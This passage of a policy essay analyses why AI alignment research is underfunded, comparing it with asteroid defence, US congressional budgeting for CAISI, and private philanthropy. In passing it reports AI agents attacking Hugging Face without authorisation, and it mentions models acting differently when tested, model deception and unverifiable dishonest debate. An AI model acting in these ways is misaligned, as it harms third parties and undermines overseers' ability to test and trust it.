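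Even a large risk doesn't justify spending unless the money reduces it, and this is the part of the case with the weakest evidence. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world in 2025, and judge that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones simply tries a range of values for effectiveness. Neither can point to a research programme that measurably lowered the risk.

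In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid doom, even on the low risk estimates they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal". But their calculation assumes the payment removes all the danger, so it measures the value of complete safety rather than the value of another dollar of research.

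Another problem is that people may not be willing, or able, to pay to avoid large risks at the same rate as small ones. Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, partly by observing how much more employers pay for dangerous work. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American output per head. Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, shows that a country may bear such a cost. But he accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

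These objections rule out treating 15.8%, or even 1%, of GDP as an established target, but they are weaker against a budget of a few hundred million dollars. To reject a budget that small, a sceptic has to be fairly confident that the risk is tiny or that the research is nearly useless, and uncertainty alone supports neither conclusion.

### Dividing the shortfall

If the United States receives 26% of the benefit and returns are logarithmic, the earlier formula puts the global optimum at about 3.8 times the American national optimum. The ratio ranges from about 2 to 15 across the returns considered earlier. Free-riding can explain why the United States would fund the research only up to its national optimum, but any shortfall below that level needs another explanation.

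Suppose the United States spends $100 million a year on AI safety. This is probably an overestimate, since it covers all of NIST's AI money, the loan to CAISI and a $20 million set of National Science Foundation grants that Shulman and Thornley mention, with some room left for DARPA. The next table compares it with three possible national optimums and ignores other countries' spending. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years works out to $1 billion a year, although they never claim that this is the best amount.

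| Assumed national optimum | Ratio to current US spending | Free-riding's share of the missing money | Free-riding's share of the lost net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $326bn a year (1% of GDP, from Jones) | About 3,300 | 74% | 7% |
| $1bn a year (Shulman and Thornley's AI budget) | 10 | 76% | 23% |
| $100m a year (the same budget with a tenth of the risk) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the $1 billion case, the global optimum is about $3.85 billion, so spending is $3.75 billion too low. Free-riding accounts for $2.85 billion of the shortfall and other causes for $900 million. The $900 million matters more because it would pay for the best projects. It would bring the world about $8 billion in net benefits, compared with $2.3 billion from the larger sum, so free-riding accounts for only about a quarter of the lost net benefit.

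AISI's budget is about $87 million a year. Even if every dollar of it replaced an American one, reliance on British spending would account for less than a tenth of the $900 million.

How much of the shortfall comes from free-riding, and how much from causes inside the United States, depends mainly on the size of the risk. If the risk is close to Ord's estimate, most of the harm comes from domestic causes. If it is much lower, the shortfall matters less, but free-riding accounts for more of it. At a tenth of the risk Shulman and Thornley assume, the United States already spends what its own interest justifies, and free-riding explains the whole shortfall. At a hundredth, the global optimum is about $38 million and there is no shortfall.

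### Reasons to pay alone, and reasons not to

The United States may gain more from alignment research than its share of world output suggests, because it hosts the leading AI developers. If its share of the benefit were 40% instead of 26%, the globally optimal level of spending would be only 2.5 times the level that is optimal for the United States alone.

The United States is also well placed to use the results. American agencies can test models before release, though this is a smaller advantage than it looks, because Britain's institute has gained access to the same models through agreements with developers. American law also applies to the companies that would have to adopt a new method, whereas Britain can't compel an American company to act on what its institute finds. Asteroid defence is a precedent for paying alone, since the United States funds most of it and it protects every country.

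Congress may see no reason to pay for research that wealthy developers already do, but these companies neglect much exploratory work. Congress could fund that work without drawing on general taxes. Jones asks whether the government should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would make the industry pay for work that no single company wants to fund.

Fear of helping rivals is a better reason for the United States to hold back. The countries that free-rode on American defence through NATO were allies, and the United States wanted them protected. But the second-largest beneficiary of published alignment research may be China, and an American government may not want to make China's AI systems more capable. This matters less for research that has little effect on capability, such as model organisms of misalignment.

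Doubt about the risk could explain low spending without any free-riding. A government that doubts the risk does not want other countries to pay for the research either. Offering the United States a matching deal like the one described earlier would be one way to tell the two motives apart. A free-riding government should accept and spend more, whereas one that thought the research worthless would refuse.

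## Asteroid defence, a global protection paid for mostly by one country

The United States pays for most of the world's defence against asteroids, although every country shares the protection. It has not yet done the same for alignment research. But the money for asteroid defence came slowly, and for years Congress asked for much more work than it funded.

### How the search began

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some of them wider than the Earth. The same year, the US House of Representatives asked for a programme to find asteroids and comets at least a kilometre across whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. One that size could do damage worldwide. NASA began the search in 1998 and promised Congress it would find 90% of these objects within ten years.

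Smaller objects are far more common and can still destroy a city. In 2005 Congress therefore told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for it. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that for about five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than the travel budget of its headquarters staff.

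NASA missed the deadline. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, attributes this to inadequate funding. By April 2025, five years after the deadline, the agency had found about 45% of the objects, up from 24% in 2014.

### Where the money came from

The table shows how the budget grew. Dreier compiled the figures up to 2019, the 2023 figure comes from the inspector general, and the last from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

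| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for near-Earth objects | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3m | Searches with telescopes on the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4m | A larger search |
| 2014 | $40.5m | A larger search |
| 2019 | $157m | Building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2023 | $135.5m | Early work on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope |
| 2024 | $296.7m | Mostly building NEO Surveyor |

The case for looking for asteroids was as strong in 2005 as in 2019, so Dreier attributes the rise in funding to politics. The first large increase came after the Obama administration gave up a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and considered sending them to an asteroid instead. NASA told Congress that a bigger search would find asteroids they could visit. It doubled its funding request for 2014 because it planned to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one.

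The White House had already settled on the larger request when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people, so the explosion doesn't explain the 2014 increase.

DART began receiving money from Congress before NASA had formally proposed it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission, was about to finish a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to follow. Dreier thinks this explains Congress's sudden interest. He works for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for asteroid defence, and he is inferring motives in the case of DART. His account of the two earlier increases is better supported, because NASA gave human spaceflight as a reason in its budget requests.

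### Three missions

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about half an hour, enough for astronomers to measure from the ground. DART's yearly costs in Dreier's table add up to about $314 million, but he was writing before launch, so the figures for later years are projections.

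In October 2024, the European Space Agency launched Hera, a follow-up mission costing about €360 million. Hera will measure Dimorphos's mass and examine the effects of the collision up close. Engineers need this information to predict how a different asteroid would respond to a similar impact.

NEO Surveyor is the most expensive of the three, at $1.6 billion. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones, and it can search closer to the Sun's direction than ground-based telescopes can. NASA plans to launch it by June 2028 and hopes to reach the 90% goal after 10 to 12 years of operation. That would be around 2038 at best, 18 years late. Without the telescope, NASA would need about 30 more years at recent rates of discovery, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*.

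The delay also made NEO Surveyor more expensive. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023, but the project received only $90 million. NASA had to revise its plans, which pushed the launch back from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes both changes to funding constraints.

Hera's cost of roughly $400 million is less than a fifth of the total for the three missions, and the United States pays for almost all the rest. This comparison is only a rough guide to the American share of world spending because it leaves out ground-based telescopes and smaller programmes in other countries.

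### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. NASA's monitoring software then found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In January 2025 the estimated chance of an impact passed 1%, the level at which NASA must warn the White House, Congress and other agencies about any object more than 10 metres across. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 members from about 30 countries, and in that role it notified the United Nations.

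The estimate rose to about 3% in February before new observations cut it to almost nothing. Estimates often rise before they fall because each observation narrows the range of paths the asteroid could take. While the Earth is still within that range, it takes up a larger share of it as the range shrinks. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the chance of impact drops to zero.

In 2014, NASA had no official procedure for warning of a possible asteroid impact. By 2025 it had one that specified in advance whom to notify and when, so officials didn't have to decide during the scare whether the danger was serious enough to report.

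### The latest budget proposals

A few months after the alert, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and its science programmes by 47%. Members of Congress objected at a hearing on asteroid defence, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. Congress rejected most of the cuts, but the White House asked for a similar reduction for fiscal 2027, which would bring NASA's total budget to $18.8 billion.

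NEO Surveyor would continue even under NASA's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that would probably end, but found that the administration had kept money for missions close to launch.

The House Appropriations Committee was more generous, approving at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* (2026). It also approved $20 million for a mission that the administration had tried to cancel a year earlier. The spacecraft would visit Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in 2029. The committee would still cut NASA's science budget by 17%, but Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) shows that planetary science, which includes asteroid defence, would lose only 1.6%, compared with 38.5%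 for Earth science.

A Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science for fiscal 2027, slightly more than in fiscal 2026. The full House had not yet passed its own bill when Smith (2026) reported this on 12 November in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

The more serious threat to the programme comes after the telescope is built. In 2025, NASA projected that its asteroid-defence budget would fall from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in fiscal 2028. Some decline is normal when a large construction project ends, but the NASA Office of Inspector General warned that at these funding levels NASA might launch no more asteroid-defence missions, even though scientists have urged it to practise a rapid flight past a threatening object.

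### Why free-riding didn't prevent the spending

NASA spent roughly $300 million on asteroid defence in fiscal 2024, much more than a simple free-rider argument would predict. By that argument, each government would leave the work to the others, and the world would spend almost nothing on it.

Asteroid defence is an exception to this prediction partly because it is close to a pure best-shot good. Astronomers need to find each dangerous asteroid only once, and an international centre collects and publishes their observations. One successful deflection would protect everyone, so a country that wants protection can pay for all of it without waiting for partners.

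The United States also gains enough from asteroid defence to justify paying for it alone. At $7 million per life, the cautious value used earlier for American lives, NEO Surveyor would repay its $1.6 billion cost if it saved about 230 Americans on average. For an impact that would kill a million Americans, the telescope would have to lower the chance by only about 1 in 4,400. The true requirement is higher, because finding an asteroid saves nobody unless someone deflects it or moves people out of its path. Even so, the world seems to be a privileged group for this good.

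Other countries can benefit from impact warnings without paying for them, but some of the benefits of asteroid missions stay in the United States. The missions produce scientific discoveries and bring work to American companies. A Californian firm built the sunshade for the NEO Surveyor telescope, another in New Mexico added the solar cells, and BAE Systems received it in Colorado, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*. SpaceX has a contract worth about $100 million to launch the telescope.

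Free-riding doesn't explain the years of neglect very well either. No other country was running a search in 2005 that could have replaced NASA's, so Congress wasn't saving money by relying on foreign astronomers. Public indifference is also a poor explanation, at least for later years, since six in ten Americans said in a 2023 Pew survey that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

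The obstacles were inside the American government. Asteroid defence competed for money with missions to Mars and other planets, and many scientists valued practical work less than exploration. NEO Surveyor failed repeatedly in NASA's competitions for planetary missions and moved forward only after asteroid defence had its own budget line. In May 2025, the office in charge still had only one full-time civil servant. Similar domestic obstacles could hold American alignment spending below its national optimum.

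### Whether the precedent fits alignment research

NASA's asteroid-defence budget in fiscal 2024 was about 20 times CAISI's budget this year. CAISI does only part of the government's safety work, but the comparison shows that Congress will pay substantial sums to prevent a catastrophe that may not happen for centuries. Whether it would do the same for alignment depends on how similar the two problems are.

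Asteroid risk is much easier to calculate than AI risk. Astronomers can count the objects in one part of the sky, estimate the total, and work out how many remain to be found. They can also track an asteroid and predict its position decades ahead. Nobody can count the ways a future AI system might go wrong, and Ord's estimate of a 10% risk rests on judgement. An official asking for alignment funding therefore can't promise to remove a known share of the danger. But calculation alone didn't persuade Congress to fund the asteroid search in 2005, so better estimates of AI risk might not bring in much money either.

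Success is also easier to check in asteroid defence. Astronomers around the world could check by telescope whether DART had changed the orbit of Dimorphos. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a model organism of misalignment, which, like Dimorphos, provides a harmless target. But a capable AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently because someone is testing it. A remedy that works on a small model may also fail on a larger one.

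AI companies profit from building the systems that alignment researchers worry about, and may resist findings that would delay a release. Asteroid defence has no equivalent opponent, because no one profits from creating the hazard. However, AI companies also fund research to make their products reliable, and no private market pays for asteroid defence on a similar scale.

The largest difference between asteroid defence and alignment research is that a deflected asteroid misses everyone, whatever other governments do, whereas an alignment method helps only if developers adopt it. Deflection can also require cooperation, since a push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another. This is one reason space agencies plan missions together through an advisory group. But they would need to agree on only one mission, while alignment may need the cooperation of every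 company that builds a powerful system.

The precedent is therefore useful for the discovery of alignment methods but offers little evidence about their adoption. It suggests that the United States could expand research without waiting for a treaty or for other countries to match its spending. It also suggests that a law requiring an agency to do alignment research would achieve little without funding. The 2005 search goal had been law for about five years before the White House first asked for a large funding increase.

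If alignment proposals compete with other computer science for general research grants, reviewers may pass over useful projects that seem less exciting, as NASA passed over NEO Surveyor. A separate budget would prevent this. Steady funding may matter more for alignment research than for a telescope, because a laboratory that loses its researchers to industry can't simply resume where it stopped.

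NASA's experience also suggests that governments fund work more readily when it serves another purpose politicians already support. Alignment research could attract money from agencies that want reliable AI for medicine or defence, but they might favour improvements to current products over exploratory work. The asteroid search avoided this problem because a telescope used to look for places to send astronauts also finds dangerous asteroids.

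## Why legislatures fund AI capability before AI safety

Domestic politics held back asteroid defence for years. It could also keep American alignment spending below the national optimum, even if there were no foreign research to rely on. Capability spending brings jobs and contracts to particular places, companies lobby for it, and politicians see it as a way to stay ahead of rival states. Alignment research prevents harms, so voters may never notice its benefits.

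### Jobs and contracts in particular districts

Each member of the US House of Representatives answers to the voters of one of 435 districts. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and brings $300 million in benefits, both spread evenly across the country. Each district pays about $230,000 and gains about $690,000. A second programme costs the same but brings only $80 million in benefits, $60 million of which goes to a single district. The country loses $20 million on the second programme, but that district's representative has far more reason to fight for it than any member has to fight for the first.

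The budget of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, suggests how strong this pull can be. NIST's funding rose by $690 million in fiscal 2026, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing. About $663 million of NIST's total funding that year went to "congressionally directed projects", which members of Congress request for particular recipients, often in their own districts. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. Few of these projects may involve AI, so they are evidence of how legislators choose what to fund rather than of capability spending.

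Alignment research could attract some of the same support, since universities are in districts too. Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley both signed the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, which asked for more money for NIST's AI work. But a grant to a few researchers supports fewer jobs than a laboratory building.

Communities don't always want AI infrastructure, either. On 1 December 2026 the House passed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reported that labour unions and energy companies backed it, while opponents complained that it would make data centres easier to build. Communities across the country have increasingly resisted data centres, and the bill makes data centre owners pay for the new power supply their facilities need. The local-benefits explanation therefore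 fits research contracts and factories better than it fits data centres.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, twice CAISI's annual appropriation, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

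AI companies spend most of their lobbying money on influencing regulation, and a company that opposes regulation has no obvious reason to oppose public research. It might even welcome alignment research that it could use for free. Lobbying probably raises capability spending and takes up legislators' attention more than it reduces grants for alignment research.

Groups that want more safety spending also lobby. The letter about NIST's funding came from 26 organisations, including advocacy groups, universities and a few companies such as the software firm Workday. None of the largest AI developers signed it in its own name.

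### Rivalry with other states

Fear of China gives legislators a reason to pay for AI capability even if nobody in their district gains. The Pentagon's request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure is the largest example. But rivalry with China doesn't always decide policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive.

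Supporters of safety work have adapted to the rivalry by presenting safety as a way to win it. The 26 organisations told appropriators that NIST's AI work was critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". When the House Science Committee approved a package of AI bills in June 2026, its chairman, Brian Babin, called the package a step toward "securing America's leadership in artificial intelligence" (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*).

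Appeals to international competition can bring in money. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by 54%, mostly by not repeating the congressionally directed projects. It requested $28 million less for quantum science and $19 million less for biotechnology, but $17 million more for AI. Nearly all the extra AI money would go to CAISI, raising its budget to $27 million. The administration justified the increase by citing the need for American "dominance over foreign competitors".

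The justification also affects how the money is spent. About $11 million of the increase would pay to test American and foreign systems for performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of advanced models, and to promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". An agency could do all of this well without finding better ways to align models.

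### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) combines US data on county presidential election results, federal disaster spending, and disaster damage. It separates spending on relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, which reduces the damage from the next one, and tests whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either.

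Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. On that estimate, a president who moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would prevent about $150 million in damage but could lose votes.

The $15 figure is less certain than the voting result because it depends on an estimate of damage that never occurred. It also covers only past spending, and further spending on preparedness might prevent less damage per dollar.

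*Preventing Prevention* (2019), by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, questions whether voters fail to reward prevention because they are myopic. Its formal model shows that rational voters could also fail to reward it, because they can't easily tell whether a politician is preventing a real danger or wasting money on a favoured interest. If Gailmard and Patty are right, teaching voters to think further ahead wouldn't help much, but independent evidence that a programme works might.

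Either version applies more strongly to alignment research. Residents can see a flood wall, and they know that rivers flood. Voters can't see that a training method stopped a model from deceiving its users, and experts disagree about how likely the deception would have been otherwise.

### The effort to put CAISI into law

The attempt to give CAISI a firm legal basis illustrates these pressures. Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorising law, which establishes the programme and sets the maximum funding Congress may give it. It then provides the money through a separate appropriations law, which it is supposed to pass every year. If Congress authorised $100 million a year for CAISI but appropriated $10 million, CAISI could spend only $10 million. Congress can also fund a programme without an authorising law, as it has done with CAISI for years.

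The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In January 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, announced that he would introduce a bill to make it permanent. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that he thought it unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed, though he wanted CAISI to focus on standards.

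In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have authorised $300 million for CAISI over three years and let the agency pay technical experts more than the usual government limits. But it would also have overridden state AI laws. Transformer reported that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress. A dispute about regulation blocked a funding increase that had support from both parties.

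The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. The part about CAISI became H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

The bill is modest. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that members considered, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It would give CAISI no power to regulate, and model testing would be voluntary for developers. The section would expire five years after becoming law. Most of the duties it lists concern security, such as stopping people from stealing or tampering with models. According to House Science Committee records, the committee then added explainability and interpretability research, which brought the bill's scope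 somewhat closer to alignment.

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. In July he told Kratsios that the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year". The reports of what happened to his attempt to raise it differ:

- FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need.
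- Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that a House rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under this rule, bills can't authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

The committee's records list the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn, so FedScoop is right about the procedure, but Transformer may be right about the reason. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Babin said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorise CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". That concern would make sense if exceeding the ceiling could have stopped the bill from reaching the House floor. Uncertainty about the amount is a weaker explanation, because a provisional $50 million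 would have been closer to Obernolte's estimate than $20 million was.

| Source of the figure | Amount for CAISI per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10m | Money CAISI can spend |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m | Authorisation, approved in committee |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | Proposal to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | $100m | Authorisation, in a draft |
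| Obernolte's amendment | $100m | Authorisation, withdrawn |

The White House asked for more than the House bill would authorise, but Obernolte's own estimate was nearly four times the request.

H.R. 9363 had still not reached the House floor when Kratsios testified in late July. Any bill that both chambers haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The fiscal 2027 appropriations are late too. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in September that most of the work on them would wait until after the November elections. In late November, Congress still hadn't agreed on overall spending levels, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

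The case supports some of the four explanations better than others. Obernolte, Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, all wanted a larger sum, so lobbying against safety research is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Instead, nobody with power over the budget seems to have wanted the money enough to change a ceiling or separate it from a larger dispute sooner. We would expect this of a programme with few local beneficiaries and little electoral reward. Free-riding fits less well, because in the remarks that Roll Call and FedScoop reported, neither Babin nor Obernolte suggested that CAISI could manage with less because Britain was already testing the same models.

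### Support that costs little

The unanimous vote is evidence that Congress is not hostile to AI safety, but it is weaker evidence that Congress will pay for it. Authorising money takes nothing away from other programmes, whereas appropriating more for CAISI may leave less for something else in the same bill.

Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, but the increase the administration requested for it was about $16 million. That is roughly a third of one percent of the $5 billion he promised for the Genesis Mission at the same hearing.

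### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the next day that the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's work. But his committee had approved H.R. 9363 almost a month earlier, so the attack can't explain that vote.

Britain responded faster. In October it promised £120 million for AISI after a series of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials prepare budgets over months, so the shutdown probably came too late to cause the increase, but the earlier incidents may well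 have contributed.

Britain's increase is the best evidence that incidents can raise safety budgets. It is less clear that they raise alignment budgets, since the government didn't earmark any of the new money for alignment.

American legislators have also focused on security. In November Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks and helps protect power grids, hospitals and water systems. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill with a Republican colleague that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes both proposals.

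ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* summarises four further bills. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Another would start a pilot scheme to bring AI experts into CISA. A third would help agencies restrict and monitor the AI agents on their networks, and shut them off if necessary. Matt Van Epps, who wrote the bill, called every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries".

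His phrase shows how a legislature can come to treat an alignment problem as a security problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developer hadn't authorised, and no hacker had targeted them, so the incident is closer to the problem alignment researchers study. But a cyberattack has victims and an agency responsible for preventing the next one, so legislators know which agency to fund. Monitoring and off switches could limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but they wouldn't make it less likely to misbehave.

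Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded help after a disaster more than work to prevent the next one, which would lead us to expect this. The new security spending will probably last, because CISA is a permanent agency and legislators find it hard to cut its budget after promising to protect hospitals, but it will probably include little alignment research. A few months of proposals can't settle the matter. Better evidence would be a separate budget for alignment research that survived for several years after the incidents had left the news.

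### The November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. This seriously challenges the claim that voters ignore AI, but the poll combined two issues. It counted a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices the same as one afraid that companies would lose control of their AI systems, and only the second has much reason to want alignment research.

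Members of both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write AI bills and assess the causes of serious incidents. One of its leaders, George Whitesides, had already persuaded the Science Committee to make CAISI study AI systems that do AI research. The caucus could give alignment funding the lasting support it has lacked in Congress.

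The early agenda is mostly about oversight. Democrats have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how the administration approved chip exports. Trahan has been reworking another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Such rules could push developers to adopt safer methods, but they wouldn't fund research to discover those methods. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take over part of their committees' work.

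### The case for legislators' priorities

Legislators may have good reasons to spend little on alignment. The risk is so uncertain that, in the earlier calculations, the same research budget could be worth far less to Americans than it cost, or many times more. A new supercomputer will at least produce something scientists can use. A legislator who must defend spending to voters could reasonably prefer the supercomputer, especially if nobody can show that past alignment research lowered the danger.

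Companies also pay for much of the research. This is a good argument against grants for refining chatbots, but not against grants for the exploratory research that companies neglect.

Kratsios raised the strongest practical objection, that agencies may be unable to hire the people they need. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this limit on the number of experts, then withdrew it too.

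CAISI has about 30 employees, if AISI's staff of roughly 100 is a little over three times as large. The White House request would pay for 34 new positions, which would roughly double that number. The increase works out at about $470,000 per position, including any equipment and computing the new staff need. At the same rate, raising CAISI's appropriation from $10 million to $100 million would mean hiring about 190 people, which an agency of its size would struggle to do in a year or two without lowering its standards.

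Hiring is a much smaller obstacle for research outside the government. The National Science Foundation could fund alignment researchers at universities without making them federal employees, and a small office could manage the grants. Much of the additional money could also go toward computing power. Doubts about recruitment therefore justify expanding CAISI's staff gradually, but they don't explain why Congress hasn't created a larger grant programme for alignment research.

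## Why private donors pay for so much of the research

Congress has not created a large grant programme for alignment research. One private donor, Coefficient Giving, now commits more to AI safety each year than the British and American safety institutes receive combined. Donors can fund research that governments neglect, but governments may see less reason to fund it themselves as private funding grows.

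### How much donors give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes bringing new people into the field. The table compares these commitments with public budgets. The figure for AISI, an annual budget of about £66 million, comes from Mint's *AI oversight*.

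| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168m |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351m |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | Over $1,000m |
| AISI, whole budget | Each year | About $88m |
| CAISI, including its loan | Fiscal 2026 | About $15m |
| NIST's other AI work | Fiscal 2026 | About $45m |

The three public budgets total about $148 million and cover a lot of work besides alignment. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that amount in 2025.

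The gap for 2026 is smaller than it looks because many of the new grants will last several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI. If the recipients spend the $1 billion over two or three years, they will spend between $330 million and $500 million a year, still at least twice the public total. If AISI spent its additional £120 million in a single year, the public total would rise to about $308 million, just below that range.

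Donors therefore outspend the British and American institutes even when the institutes' whole budgets count as safety spending. The comparison leaves out other countries' institutes, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, as well as other donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those two donors and Coefficient Giving were among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group that secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Adding the $30 million to Coefficient Giving's total would count some of the money twice.

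None of these totals separates alignment from other safety work. Individual grants are a better guide, and the largest went to an alignment group.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

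Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, co-founded Resolution and is now its chief scientist. The other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

The researchers want reasons to expect that a system will stay aligned in situations nobody can test in advance. One approach is to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour rare, given enough data and training time. The proofs will depend on simplifying assumptions, so they will also run experiments, with AI systems doing much of the work.

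In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving described an obstacle to this research. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the correct answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The same could happen if developers relied on debates between AI systems to check answers that people can't check themselves.

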